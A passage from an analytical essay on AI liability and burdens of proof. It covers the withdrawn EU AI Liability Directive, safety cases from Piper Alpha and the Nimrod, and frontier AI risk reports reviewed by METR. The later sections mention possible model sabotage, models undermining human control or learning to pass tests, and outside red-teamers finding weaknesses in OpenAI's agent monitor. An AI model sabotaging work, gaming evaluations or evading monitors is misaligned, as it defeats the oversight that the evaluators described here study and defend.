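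A defendant's breach of general duties, such as traffic rules, could have triggered the proposal's presumption, although the study says it could not. The closed list of AI-specific breaches applied only to developers of high-risk systems, and the proposal's recitals mention traffic rules among the duties that national law may impose. The criticism about proving the output's effect is stronger, because it applies whichever duty the defendant broke.

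Bertolini considered keeping the proposal unchanged even worse than withdrawing it, since a weak European law would hinder a better one. Bertolini preferred strict liability for high-risk systems. A single operator, who controls the system and profits from it, would pay for the harm and could recover the cost through insurance and prices. As a second choice, Bertolini accepted a clearer European rule based on fault.

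Strict liability suits the parked vehicle because its owner has obviously suffered damage. A rule could make the operator pay for any collision that happens while the system is driving. Strict liability is harder to apply to recruitment. The employer can't compensate everyone it rejected while using the tool, because most of them would not have got the job anyway. Somebody would still have to identify the people the tool harmed, and the employer would still say that a recruiter had decided. According to the study, strict liability would make disclosure and presumptions largely redundant. That would save money in traffic cases, but the accountant would still need disclosure of the log.

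### How the Commission abandoned it

On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme. Its annex, quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, gives the reason as "no foreseeable agreement" and adds that the Commission would consider another proposal or a different approach. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July, eight days before the Parliament published the Bertolini study. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made the withdrawal official on 6 October.

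Discussions had not got far by the time of the announcement. Lawmakers had suspended work until they adopted the AI Act, and the Commission sent them an updated text only in July 2024. Voss had planned to publish his first draft in June 2025, with a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026. National governments had held only preliminary discussions, though Poland, which was chairing them, wanted to continue. The Commission was therefore predicting a deadlock that had not yet happened, though Bird & Bird describes diplomats as indifferent to the proposal from the start.

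Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation of AI. American pressure may have influenced the decision, though the proposal's prospects were already poor. Voss told Euronews (2025) that the withdrawal was a strategic mistake and that the directive would have applied only after AI had caused harm.

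Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also justified the withdrawal by arguing that the directive would have led to different rules in different member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). In 2022 the Commission had warned that companies would face 27 liability regimes without the directive. Both arguments have some merit. The proposal let countries keep rules more favourable to claimants, so differences would have remained, but withdrawing it leaves all the differences in place.

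Parliament's legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly on 3 December 2025 not to challenge the withdrawal in court, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*. The centre-right opposed a lawsuit, and progressive members dropped the idea to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit.

### The calls to revive it in 2026

Parliament returned to the question on 22 October 2026. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "a big reluctance" among national governments for the withdrawal and said that the AI Act and the new product rules already dealt with some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had already addressed that argument in an earlier interview, saying that fines under the Act may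 punish a company but do not compensate its victims.

By the time of the debate, the Commission had proposed no replacement. The centre-right, whose votes a new law would probably need, still opposed more regulation. Stanciuc quotes Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member, as saying that people who demanded it were living on "a completely different planet".

Even a new law might not help the accountant much. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed interest in liability to incidents in which AI agents caused trouble during testing, before they went on sale. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green politician, wants an act that covers testing and development. That could fill a gap, but rules on testing and development would not settle whether a recruiter had relied on a score.

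### What claimants can use instead

Without the directive, a claimant starts with national fault law and normally has to prove the fault, the loss and the whole causal link. Judges can draw inferences from the circumstances. German courts, for example, usually infer that a driver who runs into the car in front was careless, because carelessness typically causes such collisions. The driver can defeat the inference by showing a serious possibility that something else happened, such as the car in front rolling backwards.

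This kind of inference depends on common experience, and judges have little experience of how recruiters react to a score of 38. The accountant would need figures for the company that rejected her. If it had interviewed none of the 400 applicants who scored below 50, a judge could reasonably infer that the score had decided her case too. But the company has those figures, and national law may not give her a way to get them before she sues.

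Claimants are in a better position if their right comes from EU law. Under the principle of effectiveness, national rules must not make such a right practically impossible or excessively difficult to exercise. The Court of Justice applied this principle to proof in *San Giorgio* (199/82, 1983). An Italian company sought a refund of charges that Italy had levied in breach of European law. Italian law presumed that importers had passed such charges on to their customers, and refused refunds unless the importers could prove otherwise with documents. The Court held that Italy could not impose a burden of proof that made refunds virtually impossible to obtain.

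In *W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15, 2017), a Frenchman had developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The Court held that French judges could rely on circumstantial evidence, such as the timing, the absence of the disease in his family and the number of similar cases reported, if it was serious, specific and consistent. Accepting only medical research as proof could have made such claims excessively difficult. But national law could not treat a fixed list of facts as automatically proving the link, because the 1985 product liability law put the burden of proof on the injured person.

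A judge could reason about AI in much the same way. Experts may be unable to show how a score affected a recruiter's thinking, but the judge could infer that it influenced the decision from the fact that the recruiter had the score on screen, spent 40 seconds on the CV and rejected nearly everybody with a low score. The vaccine case allows such an inference under product liability law but does not require it, so two judges with the same evidence could reach different results.

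The accountant's best claim is probably for sex discrimination. Under EU equality law, once she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. This shifts the burden of persuasion to the employer, whereas the withdrawn proposal mostly left it with the claimant. The employer would not necessarily avoid liability by insisting that a recruiter made the decision, because a recruiter who relies on a score that penalises maternity leave may also be discriminating.

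The accountant still needs those first facts. Galina Meister, an engineer of Russian origin, faced the same difficulty after a German company twice rejected her without an interview. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the Court of Justice held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, but that a national court could count its refusal to give her any information among the facts suggesting discrimination. The accountant could use a similar refusal, together with evidence that other mothers had received low scores.

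An applicant whose score fell because the tool failed to read his engineering degree has no discrimination claim. He could claim under data protection law that the company had processed inaccurate information about him, and the principle of effectiveness would apply because that right comes from EU law. The principle would not help him with an ordinary negligence claim under national law, and the employer might have no general duty to assess applicants carefully.

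## Safety cases: from oil platforms to frontier AI developers

The accountant in Ghent would have had no right to see any records until the logistics company had used its AI tool on her, and the maker of the retired teacher's pump owes him no evidence until he has broken his hip. In some dangerous industries, by contrast, an operator has to write a safety case, a document explaining why its system is safe enough, before switching it on. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, and developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to write something similar.

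### Claim, argument, evidence and context

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Whoever builds or operates the system writes it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into a claim that the system meets some safety objective, an argument for the claim, evidence for the argument, and the context in which these apply.

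Suppose the operator of an oil platform claims that a gas fire will not kill anybody in the living quarters. Its argument is that the wall around the quarters can hold back a fire for an hour, and everyone can reach the lifeboats in half an hour. The evidence is furnace tests on the wall and timed evacuation drills. The context is that no more than 120 people are on board and that valves cut off the gas within ten minutes.

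Writing the argument down makes it easier to attack. A drill on a calm afternoon is poor evidence of how quickly people can leave at night through smoke. And if a neighbouring platform keeps feeding gas into the fire through a pipeline, the furnace test no longer supports the claim, even though its result is accurate.

Buhl and colleagues describe a default in which a system is presumed unsafe until a convincing argument shows that it is safe. The operator therefore has the burdens of production and persuasion before anyone is hurt. It can't meet them just by listing the rules it followed, because its claim has to be about the outcome.

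### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. A metal plate covered the opening but did not seal it. The valve and the pump had separate work permits, and the night shift had not seen the valve permit. Gas escaped and exploded. The fire then burst the pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to other installations, and burning gas from them destroyed most of the platform. The disaster killed 167 men, many of whom had gathered in the living quarters to wait for instructions but received none.

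Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published his report in November 1990. Engineers had warned the operator, Occidental, that a large gas fire could bring down the structure within minutes, but managers had considered such a fire too unlikely to plan for. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the disaster, but Cullen thought such inspections were too superficial to test how the company managed safety. An inspector could confirm that a fire pump existed, but nobody had required Occidental to explain how the men in the living quarters would survive if the pipelines burst.

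Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. The most important was that every operator be required to submit a safety case. He also wanted to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also encouraged oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for workplaces on land. The first regulations took effect in 1993.

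Under the regulations, an operator has to show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks and taken measures to control them. It also has to show that its management system is adequate and that it has arrangements for auditing that system. It may not run the installation until the regulator accepts the safety case. It must then follow the procedures described in the safety case and review the document at least every five years. Acceptance means that the regulator considers the operator's account adequate, not that it certifies the platform as safe. Inspectors then go offshore to check parts of the account against the equipment.

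British law also puts a burden of proof on an operator that is later prosecuted. Many duties under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 require employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Once a prosecutor has proved that a company exposed people to a risk, section 40 makes the company prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The Court of Appeal upheld this in 2002, partly because the company is the one that knows what precautions were possible. This rule applied to oil companies in the same years that criminal courts presumed the Post Office's software worked.

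### Whether the offshore regime made anyone safer

Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the regime began in 1993, but this is weaker evidence that the regime works than it sounds. Drilling in the British North Sea started in 1964, and the industry's first disaster of that size came about 24 years later. If such disasters happened at random, on average once every 24 years, and nothing had improved, there would still be about a one in four chance of having none in the 33 years since the regime began.

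Oil and gas leaks happen often enough to count, and reported leaks have fallen considerably since the 1990s. But the national record of leaks, another of Cullen's recommendations, started only in 1992, so nobody can compare it with the years before the disaster. In the same period, companies also came under a new regulator, rebuilt their permit systems and moved emergency shut-off valves. Even if the fall is real, the safety case may have caused only some of it.

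HSE's own inspections are a reason for caution. Between 2004 and 2007, inspectors examined maintenance on nearly 100 installations, all of which had accepted safety cases, and found serious weaknesses on many of them, including in equipment meant to prevent or limit a major accident. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners believe in them.

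The regulations seem to have had a more modest benefit, which was to produce information that did not exist before. The company that knew most about each platform's worst hazards now had to describe them in writing to a regulator that could reject its account. The accuracy of such an account depends on who wrote it and how carefully anyone checked it.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of surveillance aircraft that had entered service in 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published his Nimrod Review in October 2009. He concluded that fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The duct had been too close to the fuel since the original design, and two later modifications had increased the danger.

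BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, had prepared a safety case for the fleet for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case included the hazard of a fire in the relevant part of the aircraft but rated it improbable.

According to Haddon-Cave, BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", often with only a recommendation for further work. BAE presented the job as complete at a 2004 meeting without telling the ministry this. The ministry's project team had given the task to somebody fairly junior, and later disposed of the outstanding hazards without a proper basis. QinetiQ, whose role was to catch such failures, supported the sign-off without checking the work adequately.

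Haddon-Cave thought the three organisations' mistakes were related. People in all of them assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. A burst hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 did not change their minds. Years of cuts and reorganisation also distracted the ministry's senior people.

The burden of persuasion was formally on those who said the aircraft was safe, but the reviewers presumed from the start that it was and accepted an unfinished analysis. A rule about who has to prove what therefore does little if the person who must be persuaded already believes the conclusion. The same thing had happened with section 69 in the courts, where a signed certificate came to count as proof that a computer worked.

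Haddon-Cave recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness, which the Ministry of Defence set up in 2010. He also wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written by people who work with the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers rather than reassurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that authorities including the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

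### Who should have to prove that an AI model is safe

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models, and the people who worry about them mostly fear catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. At first, outside evaluators looked for dangerous abilities, and some people thought a company could release a model if the evaluators found none. That rule favours a company that gives evaluators less time, because they are then less likely to find anything.

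If the developer has the burden instead, it must explain why two weeks of testing is enough. The developer is better informed because it holds the model, the training records and all the tests that went badly, and it profits if the release goes ahead. Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case lets developers choose methods that suit a particular system, so the requirement does not go out of date as quickly as a fixed list of tests.

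Critics reply that nobody knows what a proof of safety for an AI model would look like, so a law that literally required one would in effect ban AI development. Delay also does harm. Drug regulators face constant criticism for keeping useful medicines from patients, and a careful AI company that waits for approval might lose its lead to a careless one.

AI developers can't prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe, but offshore operators don't have to prove that a platform can never explode either. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that treats a model's risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. No company could show from experience that its model is below this threshold, because it would need about 30 million years without such an event to be 95% confident.

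The developer therefore has to argue indirectly. In the sketch, it argues that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Experts decide which abilities would be dangerous, and the developer presents tests showing that the model lacks them, with enough margin to allow for a year of improvements in how people use it. The safety case expires when that margin is used up. The standard is demanding, but a developer of a weak model could meet it.

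A developer can no longer argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities once tests show that it has them. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will not use those abilities. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably for much more capable systems. For those systems, the critics may well be right that an honestly applied rule would amount to a ban, at least for some time. Whether that is a fault in the rule depends on how dangerous one thinks the systems are. A regulator who would not accept "we don't know" from the operator of a nuclear reactor needs a reason to treat an AI company more leniently.

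A less obvious objection is that writing a safety case can distort the judgment of the people who write it. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks the exercise has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. An engineer whose task is to argue that a model is safe will find reasons why it is. BAE's analysts had a similar task, and Haddon-Cave wanted risk cases for a similar reason.

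### What engineers dislike about AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues come from safety engineering, where people have written safety cases for decades; Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965. They examined what they call alignment safety cases, which AI researchers and developers have proposed since 2024, and found that the people proposing them used the name and reputation of safety cases but left out most of the method.

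Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. An engineer begins a safety case while designing a system and keeps revising it until the system is scrapped. AI researchers mostly write theirs when a model is finished and the company wants to release it. The developer then reports that it tested the model and found nothing bad enough to stop the release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines. An airline trusts an engine because engineers made particular decisions throughout the design to reduce the chance of failure, and tests confirmed that those decisions worked. Passing the tests would not be enough on its own.

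An AI safety case in that tradition would cover decisions such as whether to leave material about dangerous pathogens out of the training data, or whether to adopt a design that makes the model perform better but hides its reasoning. It would also cover the company itself. Feakins and colleagues think arguments about a developer's organisation and culture probably matter more as systems become more capable, and they object to a suggestion in earlier work that such arguments matter only for less capable systems.

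They also found technical mistakes. One proposed safety case goes straight from the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack to the evidence, with no argument connecting them. Without that argument, a reader cannot tell what the evidence assumes, as the furnace test in the platform example shows. The danger is what engineers call "paper safety", a document that exists to confirm a decision somebody has already made.

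The comparison with aircraft engines has a limit. An engineer can explain why a thicker blade is less likely to crack, but an AI developer who removes some data or changes a reward usually cannot work out in advance how the model will behave, and so has to rely more on testing. Following the engineers' method would give a regulator a much better record of what the developer considered and rejected, but it would not by itself supply the missing science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests companies use.

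Feakins and colleagues also point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by the method's record in other industries, but that record is relevant only if the researchers use the same techniques. The offshore figures show that the record is not especially well measured either, so the argument from experience is weaker than it usually sounds.

### Which developers publish them, and whether they have to

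Among the large developers, Anthropic publishes the documents closest to a safety case, which it calls risk reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own policy. They concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. The February 2026 report examines possible routes to disaster, including a model sabotaging decisions inside a major government. Its section on automated research describes the threat, how staff use the models, and what the company does to reduce the risk, then gives an overall assessment. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

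Google DeepMind's safety framework also provides for safety cases, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI both publish test results with their major models. But test results are not a safety case unless somebody explains why they are good enough. In a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report covers one month, and METR wrote it, so the companies did not have to make the argument themselves.

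These arrangements are largely voluntary. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz counts the periodic risk reports among the "soft" commitments in Anthropic's policy, and reads the policy as a plan the company can change.

The law requires somewhat less than a safety case. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and one way to comply is to follow a code of practice from July 2025. Developers who sign the code send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model that justifies why its risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which the justification would fail. The report is very nearly a safety case, but signing is optional and the public may see only a summary. In California, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers since January 2026 to publish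 a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks.

Neither law makes an AI developer wait for a regulator to accept its argument before releasing a model, whereas an oil company can't start production until the regulator accepts its safety case. A developer whose report is unconvincing may face questions or a fine later, but people will already be using the model.

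### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 report is a good test of how reliable such documents are, because outsiders could compare its public and private versions. One risk it covers is that AI speeds up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's statement that its models already wrote a "large majority" of the code it put into use. According to the public version, AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

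The number two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's own policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress in its models' overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI rather than, for example, more computing power.

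The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still called a true figure above two plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

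The public statement was literally compatible with that indicator. A statement that Autopilot was off when the Tesla hit the parked car in Key Largo would also have been literally true. In both cases, the informed party could choose a true statement that left out how close the matter was.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, and found that the public report had understated the acceleration. The review appeared nearly three months after the report, in the same week that Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thought the company had already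 crossed it.

METR had already found a gap in May, when it concluded that the February report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and prepared an updated review to match. QinetiQ should likewise have got the Nimrod safety case rewritten.

### What METR saw and readers could not

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it made its finding. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, but did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

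They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The published part of the evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which has been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. A sceptical reader could fairly conclude that the public figures don't settle whether Anthropic's speed-up was above or below two in August.

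METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, though METR relied on other evidence too. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers speed up. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items, which include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR accepted the redactions but added that readers now had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

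If the redacted pages explain how to do AI research faster, publishing them could worsen the risk that the report is about, which is a serious reason to withhold them. Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but preferred the redacted report to none, and he thinks Congress should demand the full version.

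Showing confidential evidence to a public body deserves more attention than it gets. When a credit agency claims that an explanation would reveal its trade secrets, the EU's Court of Justice requires it to show the material to a court or a data protection authority. An offshore operator can't keep its worst hazards from the regulator by calling them confidential. A public body that read METR's unredacted report could check whether the evidence supported the conclusion without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors. At present, readers have to decide for themselves what to make of the redactions, and economists have some useful results on that problem.

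METR is independent, but within limits, which it disclosed. The evaluators were due to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check before they had reached a conclusion. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access if it criticised redactions. HSE inspectors do not have this worry, because they have a legal right to enter.

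### The terms on which evaluators publish

The terms had improved a good deal during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only small changes after its comments. However, they had seen only the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight.

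Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement in October. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For its November reports, METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

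OpenAI has also let outsiders test its safeguards. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors AI agents inside the company and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected the version in use, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this.

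METR could have lost its whole review under Anthropic's old terms, but it lost nothing. The new terms guaranteed publication, yet redactions removed most of METR's best evidence, probably because it had seen far more that was worth hiding. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a company is, since a company could avoid them entirely by showing its evaluators very little. Evaluators' right to say where something is missing matters a lot because it lets readers distinguish findings that the published evidence supports from those they have to take on trust.

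Without outside evaluators, a frontier developer would be in much the same position as the developer of TrueAllele, who had written most of the studies supporting his own program. But even a developer that hides nothing may not know whether its system is safe, because the companies also lack the settled methods that Cotra finds missing.

### One refused application

Suppose the housing agency had to write a safety case for its scoring tool. It claims that the tool will cause fewer than one in 500 eligible applicants to be wrongly refused. The argument is that the tool reads payslips accurately and that officials correct most of its errors. The evidence is a test on 5,000 old files. The context is that an official reads every file in full before deciding.

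If 20,000 eligible people apply each year, the claim allows for up to 39 wrongful refusals. The woman with the part-time job may be one of them, and the safety case would still be sound. Showing that the safety case was badly wrong wouldn't prove her case either. Even if the tool caused a wrongful refusal for one eligible applicant in ten, the official who handled her file might have ignored the score. A safety case is an argument about a system across many uses, so it can't establish whether the AI influenced one decision. For that, she needs her own score and the record of what the official did with it.

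The document could still help her. She would learn from it that the agency used a scoring tool, which the refusal letter did not mention, and what the agency had assumed. If access logs showed that officials typically approved a refusal 40 seconds after opening a 30-page file, the statement that they read everything would be false, and so would the argument that they catch the tool's mistakes. That evidence would be about the whole office, but a tribunal might take it into account in her case.

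The agency could also commit in its safety case to recording each score and when an official opened it. If the law required the agency to follow its safety case, as it requires oil companies to follow theirs, a missing log would be a breach of duty even if the agency had deleted it on schedule. That would help her only if the rule was already in force when she applied.

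## When a default presumption makes the informed party disclose

If the housing agency cannot produce its log, the tribunal has to decide what to infer. The agency may have deleted a damaging record, or it may never have kept one. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly in the context of sellers and company managers. Their results help explain when a presumption against a silent party leads that party to disclose what it knows, and when it only penalizes a party that has nothing to disclose.

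### Why silence can give a seller away

Imagine ten developers of scoring tools, each with a different accuracy rating from 1 to 10. Each developer knows its rating and can prove it, but none has to publish it. A city that wants to buy a tool starts by assuming that a silent developer is average, at 5.5. The developers rated 6 or higher are better than that, so they publish. The city now knows that the silent ones average 3, so those rated 4 and 5 publish too. The last three average 2, so the developer rated 3 publishes, and then the one rated 2. Only the worst developer stays silent, and the city can infer that its rating is 1.

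Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each proved a version of the result. Milgrom's salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the missing data are very unfavourable. The salesman's best choice is then to disclose everything. Milgrom suggested that such models could also describe regulation and court cases.

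The salesman may also say something true but vague, and a sceptical buyer will interpret it in the least favourable way the words allow. A sceptical reader of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report would likewise have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor just under 2, which was the central estimate in the private version.

A sceptical presumption pushes the informed party to disclose only if the reader knows that something is missing. A developer that runs forty tests and publishes thirty looks completely open if nobody has heard of the other ten. The reader also has to be free to assume that the missing information is unfavourable, but an American judge reviewing a federal rule generally starts by presuming that the agency acted properly.

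### When some developers have nothing to disclose

Managers often withhold information that investors want, such as their forecasts of annual earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained that this can last because investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent without revealing that they have it.

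The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose the quality of their systems is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A share *q* of developers have no test results, and their systems average ½. The others know their quality and can prove it. Readers assume a silent developer's quality is the average for silent developers. An informed developer therefore publishes if its quality is above that average, *t*, and stays silent if it is below.

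The silent group consists of the uninformed developers, a share *q* of the total with average quality ½, and the informed developers below *t*, a share (1 − *q*)*t* with average quality *t*/2. Since *t* has to equal the average of the whole group:

*t* = [*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*t*²/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*]

Multiplying out gives (1 − *q*)*t*² + 2*qt* − *q* = 0, and the positive solution is:

*t* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

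With 1,000 developers and *q* = 0.25, *t* is ⅓. There are 250 developers with no results, and 250 of the 750 with results stay silent because their quality is below ⅓. Average quality is ½ in the first group and ⅙ in the second, so the average across both is ⅓, which equals *t*. A developer with a quality of 0.2 gains from silence because readers assume its quality is ⅓.

If only 4% of developers lack results, *t* falls to one sixth, so only 160 of the 960 developers who know their quality stay silent. Silence also becomes more suspicious, since the share of silent developers who are hiding something rises from half to four fifths. A duty to keep logs or run tests therefore improves disclosure even if nobody has to publish the results, because it makes "we have no records" a less believable excuse.

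At the other extreme, if nobody has records, *q* is 1 and *t* is ½, which is what a reader would have assumed anyway. Canada's immigration department came close to this by deleting its Chinook spreadsheets every day, so no one could infer anything from a missing spreadsheet.

A party that keeps records may still have an excuse for not disclosing what they show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, and buyers cannot tell whether its silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. AI developers may often be in this position, because a language model can give different answers to the same question and a small test may be inconclusive.

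Trade secrets give developers another excuse to stay silent. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, explains why managers may disclose some information and withhold the rest if publishing it could affect the company's earnings. Suppose every developer has results, but publishing them reduces each one's payoff by 0.1 because it loses some advantage over its competitors. A developer whose result *t* is at the dividing line gets *t* − 0.1 by publishing and *t*/2 by staying silent. These are equal when *t* is 0.2, so a fifth of developers stay silent.

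This is why readers can't assume the worst about the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November 2026 assessment. Showing it confidentially to a public body would cost Anthropic less than publishing it, so a refusal to do that would be more suspicious. In the example, halving the cost of disclosure to 0.05 also halves the share of parties that stay silent, to a tenth.

### What a presumption does to silence

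In these models, readers work out for themselves what silence probably means. A legal presumption can impose a different answer.

Suppose a court has to assume that every silent developer's system has a quality of 0. Every informed developer with a better result now publishes it. With *q* = 0.25, this reveals the 250 bad results that were hidden before. But the court also treats the 250 developers with no records as the worst in the market, although half of them have above-average systems. If only 4% lack records, the presumption reveals 160 hidden results and unfairly penalises 40 developers. A harsh presumption is therefore easier to defend once most developers keep records.

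If the court must instead assume a quality of 1 when a party publishes nothing, nobody gains by publishing. The American presumption of regularity and the English presumption that computers work correctly come close to this rule.

The calculations so far treat *q* as fixed, but companies can choose whether to test. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, argued in *Commons Ignorance* (2004) that environmental law gives companies reasons not to study the harm their products and pollution may do. Regulators and victims usually have to prove the harm, so a study can create evidence against the company that paid for it. In the example, if the court presumes the best, a developer gets 1 by not testing and an average of ½ by testing, provided the court can order it to hand over the results. If the court presumes the worst, the developer gets 0 by not testing and still averages ½ by testing, so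 the test is worth running if it is cheap enough.

Wagner's argument applies better to the maker of a small scoring tool than to the largest AI developers, which have to test their models constantly to find out whether they work. The tool's maker will test whether it is fast and whether officials like it, but may prefer not to find out how it reads payslips from part-time jobs. The new Product Liability Directive's presumption for non-disclosure would not apply, because a company that avoided the test has no results to withhold.

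### Which side should bear the burden

Either side in the housing dispute might have evidence. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, considers an arbitrator who must decide how much a defendant should pay a plaintiff. The arbitrator relies on what the two sides submit but does not know how much either side knows, so the unravelling argument "has no force". Shin finds that the arbitrator should put the heavier burden on the side likely to be better informed.

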